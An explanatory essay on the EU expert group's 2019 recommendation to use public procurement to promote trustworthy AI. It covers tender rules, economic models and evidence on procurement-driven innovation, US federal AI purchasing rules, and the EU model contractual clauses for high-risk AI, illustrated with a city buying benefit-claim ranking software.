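# The EU expert group's 2019 case for using public procurement to promote trustworthy AI

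## What did the EU's expert group recommend on public procurement in 2019?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, or Expert Group, was an independent panel of 52 people that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive body, from June 2018 to July 2020. On 26 June 2019 it published 33 non-binding recommendations on AI policy and investment. One dealt with public procurement, the purchase of goods, services and works by public bodies under legal rules on competition and equal treatment. The Expert Group wanted governments to spend some of their procurement money on new kinds of AI, and to buy only AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

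### The group and its two documents

The Commission created the Expert Group to help carry out its AI strategy of April 2018, which aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for the social and economic changes it would bring, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from 28 countries, and from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer bodies and other civil society organisations. Under their rules of procedure, they adopted documents by consensus and voted only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead.

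The Commission asked the group for two documents. One, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, came out on 8 April 2019 and offers voluntary guidance to people who build or use AI. It defines trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with all applicable law), ethical (adhering to ethical principles and values) and robust (technically and socially, since a system built with good intentions can still do harm). The definition covers the people and processes around a system as well as the software.

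An earlier draft had only two parts, one of which combined law and ethics. More than 500 people commented on it, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to head off binding rules. The group then separated law from ethics and made obeying the law a condition in its own right. It used the definition and four underlying principles to derive seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

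The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* less than three months after the Guidelines, this time writing for EU institutions and member states. In the introduction, the members called the Guidelines an important first step in identifying the AI that Europe wants, but not enough to secure its benefits. They expected public bodies to help as players in the data economy, as standard-setters and as "a procurer of Trustworthy AI systems". The document has 33 headings, under which ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose three founders contributed to the text, counted over 100 detailed recommendations in its notice, also titled *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*.

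### Where a public buyer can set requirements

Public procurement accounts for over 15% of EU GDP, according to the Commission's 2025 AI action plan, which the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Procurement in the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*. That total covers everything governments buy, from road repairs to hospital supplies, and AI is a small part of it. Sanchez-Graells remarks that the hope of turning this spending into a market for innovative products is long-standing.

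A public body making a large purchase must run a tender. It publishes what it wants and how it will choose, firms submit bids, and it must judge them all by the published rules. If it breaks those rules, a losing bidder can go to court. A buyer can therefore set requirements for an AI system only at the points in the tender where the law allows them.

Suppose a city pays housing benefit and has staff to check only a small share of the claims. It wants software that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error, so that caseworkers can check the most likely ones first. A poor ranking would waste their time, and a biased one would lead them to keep investigating the same kinds of family.

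The city can begin with exclusion, which means turning firms away for past conduct. EU law obliges buyers to exclude firms convicted of offences such as corruption or fraud, and lets them exclude firms that had an earlier public contract terminated for poor performance. The city then applies selection criteria, which test whether a bidder is fit to do the work. It might ask for sound accounts, qualified staff, and references from earlier projects in which the firm tested a ranking model for bias. The technical specifications cover the product rather than the company. The city can require the software to give a caseworker the reasons for each ranking, to make no use of nationality, and to keep its error rates within stated limits for different groups of claimants. The city rejects any bid that misses a mandatory specification, however low its price.

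The city uses award criteria to compare the remaining bids. It might give 40 points for price, 40 for accuracy and 20 for safeguards. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (2025) explains that a buyer can reward bidders who show how they designed and tested a system to avoid bias. However, a firm with weak safeguards can make up the lost points by offering a lower price. The criteria must also relate to what the city is buying, so it cannot award points for a company's general good works. Contract performance conditions, the last type, bind the winner for as long as the contract runs. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* lists terms on data governance, access to source code for audits, liability for breaches of fundamental rights, and a way for affected people to complain and obtain a remedy. The city needs these terms in the third year, when the claimants have changed and nobody has retested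 the model.

### The procurement recommendation

The Expert Group made its recommendations under the heading "Make strategic use of public procurement to fund innovation and ensure trustworthy AI". Jenkins (2019) summarised them in *EU agency calls for 'human-centric' AI in public service*, an article for The Mandarin, an Australian news site for public servants. The group recommended that governments set aside money within their procurement for innovative AI. They should also identify, assess and deal with the risks, and consult the relevant authorities before buying, to prevent security and privacy problems. Their "eligibility and selection criteria" should state that any AI system offered must be lawful, ethical and robust.

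Assessing the risks before publishing the tender is practical because the city can still change anything at that stage, including whether to buy software at all. If the data protection authority objects to matching benefit records with tax records, the city can quickly rewrite the specification. Once the city has signed the contract, EU law limits how far it can alter it without a new tender, and the supplier will want payment for the changes.

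The passage on criteria is worded more loosely. The Expert Group probably used "selection" in its everyday sense, but in procurement law, selection criteria test the bidder, while "lawful, ethical and robust" describes a system. A city that took the wording literally could check whether a company has an ethics policy and never look at its software. The requirement belongs mainly in technical specifications and contract terms. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a later practical guide from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), discusses technical specifications, award criteria and contractual clauses. The recommendation still had to be put into procurement terms, and DataEthics.eu's *Recommendations White Paper on Data Ethics in Public Procurement* was one attempt. It spreads the requirements over five stages, from a preliminary risk assessment to carrying out the contract. The AI Act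 and the EU model clauses, which are voluntary contract terms, came later still.

The idea that a supplier would change its product to suit a city rests on an economic argument about demand. The Expert Group's ambition was that trustworthy AI "should become the only kind of AI in Europe", according to a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019).

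### The other recommendations for the public sector

Three more recommendations in the same chapter affect what the city would be buying. On human-centric services, the Expert Group wrote that people should be able to deal with a human when an AI-based service goes wrong, or whenever they ask to. It added that AI should not lead to fewer public services or to poorer human relationships within them. The benefits office would therefore need to keep enough caseworkers to overrule the software, which would reduce the savings that probably justified the purchase.

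The recommendation to treat government as a platform mostly concerns data. It covers digitising public records, teaching officials to handle them, and building public databases of non-personal data on which others can develop AI. It also includes a procurement rule that contracts between a public body and a company should require the company to hand back the data produced under them, so that the public sector can reuse it. According to Jenkins, the exceptions are data whose return would infringe the company's intellectual property and data of no public interest. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a law-firm summary, describes the rule more cautiously, as a requirement for governments to "consider". The intellectual property exception could exempt much of this data, because a vendor might well argue that a log of every claim its model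 ranked, with the score, reveals how the model works.

The city would need that log to follow the remaining recommendation, on fundamental rights. The Expert Group asked for methods to check whether decisions that rely on data-driven systems are biased against individuals compared with similar decisions. It also wanted an explanation for anyone significantly affected by such a decision, and public funding for bias-detection tools that civil society groups could use to challenge the authorities. Without the scores and the results of the checks, neither the city nor an outside group could make the comparison. So the return of data, which the Expert Group listed under innovation, helps accountability at least as much.

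### Reactions

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, liked the procurement idea. In techUK's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the association welcomed the focus on public purchasing "as a tool for increasing the adoption of AI". That is only half of what the Expert Group had proposed. On regulation techUK was much cooler. It objected to a mandatory trustworthy-AI assessment for private companies whose systems could significantly affect people's lives, and asked the Commission to wait for the results of a trial of the Guidelines. It also found many of the recommendations so broad that readers could interpret them in several ways. For procurement this is a serious complaint, since EU law expects a buyer to write criteria that all reasonably informed bidders will understand alike, and "ethical" on its own does not come close. Chivot (2019),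 in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, spoke for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and likewise thought the group had leaned too far towards ethics.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, took the opposite view. Its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the Expert Group and had watched the drafting. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* argued that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as soon as possible, in government as well as business, and that this worked against making AI trustworthy. Hidvegi wanted safeguards, red lines and enforcement before more uptake. Access Now applauded the call to ban mass-scale scoring of citizens but objected to the document as a whole. That objection fits the procurement passage less well than some others, because there the Expert Group attached a condition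 to the spending, although only as advice.

Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, found significant deficits in the group's framing, representation and expertise. His paper, *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020), also faulted the group for failing to acknowledge the power and infrastructure on which modern information economies rest. The point about infrastructure applies to the benefits office too, because a city that buys ranking software may also be committing itself to one company's cloud service, data formats and updates. Even if the software passed every test of lawfulness and fairness on the day of purchase, the city could find five years later that it cannot afford to leave, although handing back the data would help a little.

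Several critics objected to the group's membership. IPS Journal's *Europe's AI divide* complains of "an overwhelming number of industry representatives" and just four ethicists, and calls the policy recommendations mostly "not actionable". Smuha replies that the need for consensus kept any one camp from imposing its views, and that members often did not divide by camp on the most contested points. This is a fair reply to the charge of domination, but it does less to answer the worry about dilution, since a group that needs everyone's agreement tends to settle on wording that nobody minds. In the Guidelines, for instance, the most dangerous uses of AI were first called "red lines" and then "critical concerns". Hasselbalch (2019), a member of the group, defends the outcome in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*. She says that only the title changed, that the uses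 themselves stayed in, and that the term "red lines" returned in the Recommendations. She also saw the Recommendations as helping to put the ethics into practice, which is a generous view because no government had to follow them.

### Can the two aims conflict?

The aims of promoting innovation and buying trustworthy AI can conflict, as the benefits office shows. If the city has money that it may spend only on innovative AI, it will look for an AI answer even where a simple random sample of claims or two more caseworkers would work better. New products also have short records, so if the city demands three years of evidence on error rates, it will shut out the young firms that the innovation money is meant for. If it waives that evidence, it gives up on the requirement that the AI be robust. A subtler problem is that a buyer who gives points for both novelty and safeguards lets bidders trade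 one for the other.

Read together, the Expert Group's recommendation and its Guidelines put trustworthiness ahead of innovation. The recommendation's criteria apply to AI systems in general, with no exemption for innovative ones, so a system bought with innovation money has to meet them too. If a city makes the criteria mandatory specifications, a system that fails them cannot compensate by being novel. The advance risk assessment also gives the city a chance to notice that it does not need AI. The Expert Group went further in the Guidelines, which supply the meaning of "ethical". It wrote that if developers and users can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

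However, a buyer has to work out that reading for itself, and may not if it is under pressure to spend. Jenkins's summary of the procurement passage includes both aims but doesn't rank them. Later policy suggests that the two are easily separated. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *European Commission wants to see more AI procurement*, describes a Commission report that urged member states to increase procurement investment in innovative digital solutions, while the advice to provide legal and technical support for buying trustworthy AI was "tucked away in a different part". He thought the priorities for public money needed clarifying.

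A more immediate difficulty for the city in June 2019 would have been telling whether a bid met the standard. The Guidelines included a list of questions for assessing a system, but the Expert Group had only just begun testing it and was collecting comments until December. The group presented the final version in July 2020, as its mandate ended. The European Commission describes the list as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. A supplier could fill it in for its own product, and the city would then have to decide whether to believe the answers.

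## Why would government purchasing make AI more trustworthy?

A supplier that answers an ethics checklist honestly may have to pay to fix the problems it finds. If its customers never ask about such problems, a rival that skips the work can charge less. The economic case for procurement starts from this disadvantage. The economists Naudé and Dimitri (2021) made that case, with a small mathematical model, in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. By "human-centred" they mean AI that follows ethical guidelines such as the Expert Group's.

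### From principles to products

The argument begins with the weakness of ethical principles. Naudé and Dimitri cite Hagendorff's review, which concluded that AI ethics guidelines mostly fail to affect developers' decisions, and Calo's point that a company suffers no tangible penalty for dropping a principle when it becomes inconvenient. Competition also discourages testing, because a firm that stops to test its system loses time to one that doesn't. The argument assumes that trustworthiness costs extra and that private customers won't pay for it. That is plausible for bias in the benefits software, since the families harmed by the bias don't buy the software, but less plausible for accuracy, which every customer wants.

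A large buyer could give suppliers the reward they now lack for making AI trustworthy. The EU's more than 250,000 public authorities together spend over €2 trillion a year, but they act as a large buyer only if they ask for similar things and can tell whether they have received them. If one city wants reasons for every ranking an AI system produces and the next wants the lowest price, suppliers have no common demand to design for.

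Suppliers would build the features that governments require into their products. A firm that expects many public tenders has good reason to design for audit logs and bias tests from the start, since adding them to a finished system is usually harder. But it will do so only if it expects the demand to last and finds changing the product more worthwhile than writing better paperwork about the old one.

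Finally, the improved products reach other customers. An insurer buys the same ranking software to check its own claims, and the safeguards come with it. The Expert Group's hope that trustworthy AI would become the only kind in Europe depends on this happening widely, and on suppliers selling every customer the same version. The supplier would probably keep the audit log, because nobody gains much by removing it, but might drop the ban on using nationality if an insurer thinks that nationality predicts fraud.

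### Paying for research before buying the product

Naudé and Dimitri most emphasize pre-commercial procurement, a method the European Commission introduced in 2007. A public body uses it to buy only research and development, when nothing on the market meets its need. Suppose a city needs software that ranks benefit claims accurately and explains each ranking, and no existing product does both. The city first consults the market in public and then announces an open call. In phase one, the companies it invites submit draft designs. It picks some of them to build prototypes in phase two, and some of those to produce a few working units for testing in phase three. The Commission advises keeping at least two firms until the end, so that no single solution dominates. The city and the firms share the risk of failure, and the firms normally keep the intellectual property.

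To buy the winning system in quantity, the city then has to run a separate tender, open to any firm, because others may have developed something as good in the meantime. A company that reached phase three has an advantage but could still lose. The city therefore needs to write the safeguards into the second tender as well, or a cheaper product without them could win. A later method, the innovation partnership, combines the research and the purchase in one procedure.

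A buyer that cares about ethics benefits from being able to inspect the work several times before committing to a product. Naudé and Dimitri recommend outside audits, "red teams" that look for flaws, and rewards for people who find bias. They also want the buyer to keep monitoring the product afterwards, because a system that continues to learn can drift from what the buyer approved.

Naudé and Dimitri describe three completed projects. Five European hospitals commissioned a telemedicine system for intensive care, and the Dutch company NewCompliance went on to sell its solution to hospitals in the EU and the US. The Danish Market Development Fund sponsored a project in which a group of Danish hospitals sought self-driving robots to disinfect their buildings with ultraviolet light. Blue Ocean Robotics, which developed them, later sold its robots to hospitals around the world during the COVID-19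 pandemic. The Dutch province of North Brabant paid for an application that helps drivers avoid traffic jams, and its maker, Be-Mobile, expanded. These projects show that publicly funded products can find other customers, but they provide no evidence on ethics because Naudé and Dimitri report only sales, investment and growth, and no ethical requirement that the suppliers had to meet.

### The incentive in numbers

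The model begins with a firm deciding how much to spend on developing an AI system. If it spends C, its chance of success is a(1 − e^(−bC)). Here a is the highest chance that any amount of money can buy, and b sets how quickly spending approaches it. If the system works, the firm earns revenue R. Its expected profit is therefore

R × a(1 − e^(−bC)) − C.

The first euro of spending adds abR to expected revenue, and each further euro adds less. So the firm invests only if abR is greater than 1, in which case its best level of spending is ln(abR)/b.

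If a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and R = 8, with money in millions of euros, then abR is 0.8. The first euro invested returns only 80 cents, so the firm invests nothing.

Now suppose the state offers to pay the firm €12 million more if the system works than if it fails. The firm also keeps its revenue from other customers, so success is worth €20 million more than failure, and the value that has to exceed 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2. The firm does best by spending a total of ln(2)/0.2, or about €3.5 million, which gives it a 25% chance of success. If the state pays nothing for failure, it can expect to pay 12 × 0.25, or €3 million, and the firm can expect a profit of about €1.5 million.

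In Naudé and Dimitri's model, the state is more likely to fund a proposed system if its ethical level is higher. The chance of technical success depends on C + E, where C is spending on development and E is the cost of reaching that ethical level. A euro spent on ethics therefore helps the software work as much as a euro spent on development.

### What happens when the firm chooses its ethics budget

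That last assumption has a consequence that Naudé and Dimitri don't draw. Write T for the total budget, C + E, θ(E) for the chance of funding, and q for whatever the state pays if the project fails. Expected profit in the example is then

θ(E) × [20 × 0.5(1 − e^(−0.2T)) + q − T].

The part in square brackets depends only on total spending, so moving a euro from development to ethics leaves it unchanged and raises the chance of funding. On these equations, the firm should therefore spend its entire budget on bias tests, documentation and the like, and nothing on writing the software, which would still have at least a 25% chance of working. The firm would also spend somewhat more than 3.5 in total, because a little extra costs almost nothing at that point and still improves its odds of funding.

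Some ethics work improves the product. For example, checking the training data for bias may well uncover ordinary errors too. But a complaints procedure for claimants, however valuable, won't make the rankings more accurate.

The model is easy to fix by letting only development spending affect technical success. The firm then spends about 3.5 on development whatever it does about ethics, and can use some of its expected €1.5 million profit to improve its chance of funding. If the city instead makes a standard mandatory, the firm will meet it as long as doing so costs less than that €1.5 million. The model therefore still supports the main claim that a public buyer can bring a reluctant firm into the market and get it to pay for safeguards, provided the payment covers both development and safeguards.

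A more serious weakness is that Naudé and Dimitri assume the state knows the ethical level of what it funds. In their equations, a firm that fails to win funding loses nothing, so it has not yet spent anything on ethics when the state chooses. The state is therefore choosing between promises. If it can see only a document about the safeguards, the cheapest way for a firm to compete is to improve the document. Naudé and Dimitri call for verification but accept that buyers cannot verify every important claim.

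How much a buyer can observe depends on what it asks for. The city can run a ranking model on its own old claims and compare the error rates for different families. Language models are harder to check. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, examined system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model in ordinary language. Officials can read them without technical training, and both a US executive order of 2025 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treat them as something to govern. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found that the evidence does not consistently show that system prompts give stable control over a model's behaviour. A buyer who approves the wording could therefore have what they call a "false sense of control".

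### Evidence that public demand changes products

The better evidence on procurement is about innovation and comes from Germany. A 2009 reform clarified that public buyers could ask for innovative features in their tenders. Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2020), in *Public Procurement of Innovation*, used a survey of 3,410 firms to see whether this made a difference. About a fifth of the firms had won a public contract between 2010 and 2012, but only 3% had won one that involved innovation work. Over a third of that 3% were in electronics, IT or telecommunications.

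Their earlier working paper, *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (2018), estimates that new products' share of turnover was 8.7 percentage points higher among firms with innovation contracts than among comparable firms. This is a big effect, since the average share in the whole sample was only 8.7%. Ordinary public contracts had no detectable effect.

Firms that win such contracts are likely to be more inventive anyway, and the gap was 18 points before the researchers allowed for other differences. They therefore also followed 1,310 of the firms over several years, comparing changes in the winners' sales with changes at other firms. Winning an innovation contract was associated with about 52% more turnover from new products. This makes the simplest alternative explanation, that good firms win contracts, less convincing, but it doesn't rule out all others.

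Most of the gain, about 7 of the 8.7 points, came from products that were new to the firm but already existed elsewhere. Czarnitzki and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on products new to the market. This gives little support to hopes that procurement will produce breakthroughs, but spreading existing products may be enough for trustworthy AI, because audit logs and bias tests already exist and the task is to get more suppliers to use them.

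More recent German work also suggests that what a contract specifies matters. In *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026) found that firms with more exposure to public procurement introduced slightly fewer products new to the market and earned more from existing ones. The researchers suspect that contracts reward firms for delivering exactly what is specified. *Public procurement can hinder innovation*, a discussion paper that also uses German data, notes that price alone decides most tenders. A city that adds safeguards to its specification is therefore working against usual public purchasing practice.

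In the German study, Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated that innovation contracts added €13 billion to sales of new products in 2012, or 0.37% of GDP. They did not know how much of this the government had paid, so they could not tell whether private demand rose at all.

A study of facial recognition in China comes closer to answering that. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 firms in the industry and 28,023 government contracts involving them. To test whether access to government data helps a firm develop commercial products, they compared firms whose first contract was with police or another security agency. Some of these agencies were in areas with many surveillance cameras per person, and others were in areas with few. Firms working for agencies in the high-camera areas could expect far more video to train on.

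Over three years, the firms with access to more data released about 1.9 more commercial software products than the others, a rise of 20% on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government, a rise of 52%. The two groups had been developing at a similar pace before the contracts. The count of commercial products is approximate because the machine-learning model the researchers used to sort software by type of customer was right about 72% of the time. Their results held up when they made the sorting stricter.

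Companies can use what they develop for the state in products they sell to other customers. A system that tracks faces across police cameras can become one that tracks shoppers around a store. However, Beraja and colleagues designed their comparison to isolate the effect of data, and neither they nor the German researchers measured whether any product became fairer, safer or easier to audit. A city that demands safeguards doesn't give its supplier anything as useful as data. Companies reuse algorithms in other markets because they make money there, and they may have no such reason to reuse safeguards.

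### Are public buyers big enough?

The benefits office might be an important customer for a small firm that sells only to cities. It hardly matters to the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, which has customers in every industry. In the worked example, the state's extra €12 million was more than the firm could earn from everyone else. A company with €8 billion in private sales would do better to turn down the same sum if the requirements cost it more than 0.15% of those sales. Or it could make a separate version for government, which would satisfy the city and change nothing for other customers. Naudé and Dimitri's model leaves this case out because it sets the profit of a firm without public funding at zero.

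Even the US federal government has limited access to the developers of large models. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, acknowledged this in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies often buy language models through resellers or as part of other software, and OMB warned that what they can then find out or change depends on whether the developer cooperates. It also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

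One reply is that public buyers can act together. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the US government, has written a standard clause for purchases of language models, effective 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause mainly protects government data. It overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, and the supplier must pass it on to subcontractors that develop or run the model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported objections to a draft from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final version included changes some industry groups had requested. Companies don't usually fight terms that don't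 burden them, so a joint buyer does seem to have some power, though GSA had to bargain.

Another reply is that the city doesn't need to change the underlying model. Much of what it wants, such as the log, the explanation shown to a caseworker and the option to overrule a ranking, is part of the software built around the model, and the firm that builds that software may depend heavily on public customers. This is probably the more practical route for a city, but it achieves less than the Expert Group hoped for, because it improves the benefits office's system without changing the general-purpose model that everyone else uses.

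### Whose values does the buyer promote?

Naudé and Dimitri expect pre-commercial procurement to avoid harmful products because public authorities define the need, so solutions must meet ethical requirements "in compliance with the mission of the State". The Chinese contracts are a strong counterexample, because security agencies wanted to identify people in the street and suppliers became better at it. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned in an earlier version of their study, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties.

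In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. OMB describes the policy as "promoting innovation and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence", a goal similar to the Expert Group's recommendation.

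OMB turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Agencies must put the principles into every new contract for a language model, except in national security systems, and add them to existing contracts where practicable. At a minimum, they must request the developer's policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. The first three are the supplier's own disclosures. Agencies should also make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

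European buyers also want truthful answers, but they and US buyers could disagree about what counts as neutral. The Expert Group's fairness requirement seems to encourage developers to adjust models to treat groups more equally, and a US official might regard that adjustment as ideological. OMB lets agencies ask vendors what they have changed to comply with foreign regulation. A company selling to both governments could end up making two versions of its model.

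Defenders can answer that procurement is only a tool, and that the standard has to come from elsewhere. In the EU it comes partly from law. The Expert Group put "lawful" first in its definition, and a city that bought a discriminatory system could be taken to court. This is a good answer where courts are independent and the law covers the harm in question, but it offers little protection elsewhere. It also implies that governments can use purchasing to strengthen a standard but can't rely on it to determine what the standard should be.

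The American rules also show how quickly a government can use its purchasing power, since the contract requirements came less than five months after the order. But such rules can be withdrawn just as quickly. The Department of Energy (2026) notes in a letter on applying the principles that OMB's April 2025 AI memos had replaced those of the previous administration. The December memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. A supplier may reasonably hesitate to redesign a product for a rule that could be withdrawn before the new version is ready.

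## How was the recommendation turned into contract clauses, standards and law?

Amsterdam used contracts to turn ethical principles for AI into obligations for suppliers. A signed contract binds the supplier until it ends, whereas a government can replace a purchasing memo within months. The city was already using algorithms to check parked cars and spot rubbish in the streets, and it wrote standard terms for buying such systems from outside suppliers. Those terms became the basis for model clauses that any public body in the EU can use.

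### From Amsterdam to the EU model clauses

The terms centred on openness. *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) lists technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability. Technical transparency opens the model and its code to inspection, procedural transparency covers the choices and data used to build it, and explainability means that an official can tell a resident why the system produced a particular result. According to *Standard Clauses for fair use of Algorithmic Systems* (Naves, 2021), the terms also covered continuity and the quality of the system and its data.

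Accounts differ on when Amsterdam wrote its procurement terms for AI. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) dates them to 2018, before the Expert Group had recommended anything. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* says the work began in late 2019 and describes it as translating ethics frameworks, notably the Expert Group's Guidelines, into clauses. The later date fits that description better, since the final Guidelines came out in April 2019. By NGI's account, the terms are based more on the Guidelines than on the procurement recommendation.

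The European version followed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The draft combined the proposed Act with articles from Amsterdam's terms, as Naves explains in *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (2023). Naves worked on it with the Commission's industry and digital policy departments. In *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion*, Living-in.eu invited public bodies and experts to review it. The Community of Practice on the Procurement of AI, a Commission-supported network of public buyers, published the clauses on 29 September 2023.

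The AI Act became law in 2024, and a revision of the clauses followed on 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a full version for high-risk AI systems, a light version for others, and a commentary on how to use them. The Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems.

Both versions are voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and does not reflect an official Commission position. Buyers who use it "carry full responsibility". Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* calls the clauses the Commission's recommended path for public bodies, which is hard to reconcile with that disclaimer.

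### What the high-risk version lets a city demand

The city with the benefit-claims software should start from the high-risk version. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and software that scores a family's claim from its circumstances very probably does that. If so, a supplier couldn't rely on the exemption by arguing that ranking claims only prepares for a caseworker's decision.

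Article 2 of the clauses, on risk management, requires the supplier to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The supplier must test the software before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and the city can insist on a test in its own environment. The supplier must also keep the risk assessment up to date until the contract ends. These requirements are weaker than they could be because the remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". A city that wants a say in what is acceptable has to write its own limits into the contract.

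Article 3 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The supplier must also look for bias and correct it, especially where the system's outputs affect its future inputs, as they do in benefit checks. If caseworkers mostly check single parents, most of the errors they find will be single parents' errors, and a model trained on the results will flag more single parents for checking. The city can weaken this feedback loop by also checking a random sample of claims, which the supplier cannot do for it.

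The drafters warn that Article 3 assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A small firm that builds on a general-purpose model may not have that access, and so can hardly vouch for the model's training data. Marxen (2025), in a talk on German AI procurement, points out that the clauses also treat the supplier as the system's provider, which has most of the duties under the Act, and make no special arrangements for cases where the roles are divided differently.

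Article 4 requires the supplier to give the city enough documentation for it or an outside expert to judge whether the system complies. This includes the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, the design trade-offs, and signed test reports. The supplier must update the documentation whenever a change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

Article 5 requires automatic logs, which the supplier keeps for the length of the contract and then gives to the city. Live access is optional. The logs must capture events that could signal a risk to people's rights, but the article doesn't expressly require a record of every claim and its score, so the city should specifically ask for one.

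Article 6 requires the system to be transparent enough for the city to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 7 adds that staff must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its results and stop it. A caseworker can disregard a high ranking after reading the file, but a claim that the software wrongly ranked near the bottom is much harder to catch because nobody opens it.

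The optional Article 14 may be the most useful term for claimants. If the city includes it, the supplier must help explain how the software contributed to a decision and provide the technical information behind a particular output, which the city may pass on to the person affected. Another optional paragraph extends this duty to source code and data sets. Suppliers will probably resist that paragraph more than any other, and a city could accept the explanation alone.

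The supplier does much of the checking itself. Under Articles 10 and 11, it sets up a quality management system and then verifies that the software conforms. Article 20 balances this by letting the city audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The city may send in an auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must fix it by a reasonable deadline or be in default. The city pays its own auditor and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee, unless the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. A small city may therefore never have the budget to use its audit right.

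Articles 15 to 18 set out rights over data. Data that the city provides, or that the parties create under the contract, belongs to the city. The supplier may not use it for anything else unless the parties agree otherwise, and must destroy it on request. This resembles the Expert Group's proposal that companies should hand back data produced under public contracts. However, the contract defines "Data Sets" as data used to develop the system, so the scores that the software produces in daily use might not count unless someone later trains a model on them. The city would do well to list these scores in the annex on data.

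The clauses are a schedule to a longer contract. As the Public Buyers Community noted of the 2023 version, they contain no conditions on acceptance, payment, delivery times, applicable law, liability or intellectual property in general. The clauses can put the supplier in default, but the main contract determines how much the supplier must then pay. If that contract caps damages at a month's fees, paying them may be cheaper for the supplier than fixing a fault.

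The light version drops the conformity assessment, the quality management system and the section on audits and public registers. But according to Oregon State Bar's comparison, the supplier's help with a fundamental rights assessment and with explaining decisions is standard in the light version and optional in the high-risk one. A buyer can read both versions and borrow from either.

### The blank annexes

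Article 8 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which largely determine how well the ranking software works. It requires an "appropriate level" of each and leaves the details to Annexes G and H. Annex G contains a single instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. Annex H adds two general paragraphs about resisting errors and attacks. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls Article 8 "an empty shell" and finds that the 2025 revision changed almost nothing of substance.

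Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to fill the blanks by citing a technical standard, negotiating the content with the supplier or asking bidders to propose it. In each case, someone other than the buyer would set the rule. Only a very skilled buyer could write demanding annexes alone, and such a buyer would have little need for the model clauses. Sanchez-Graells also worries that a city might attach the clauses and assume it has dealt with the problem.

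Marxen similarly complains that the clauses repeat the law without making it concrete, and adds that they copy it imperfectly. Under the Act, providers must consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18, but the clauses' article on risk management leaves this out. The omission is unfortunate for software that decides which families face an investigation.

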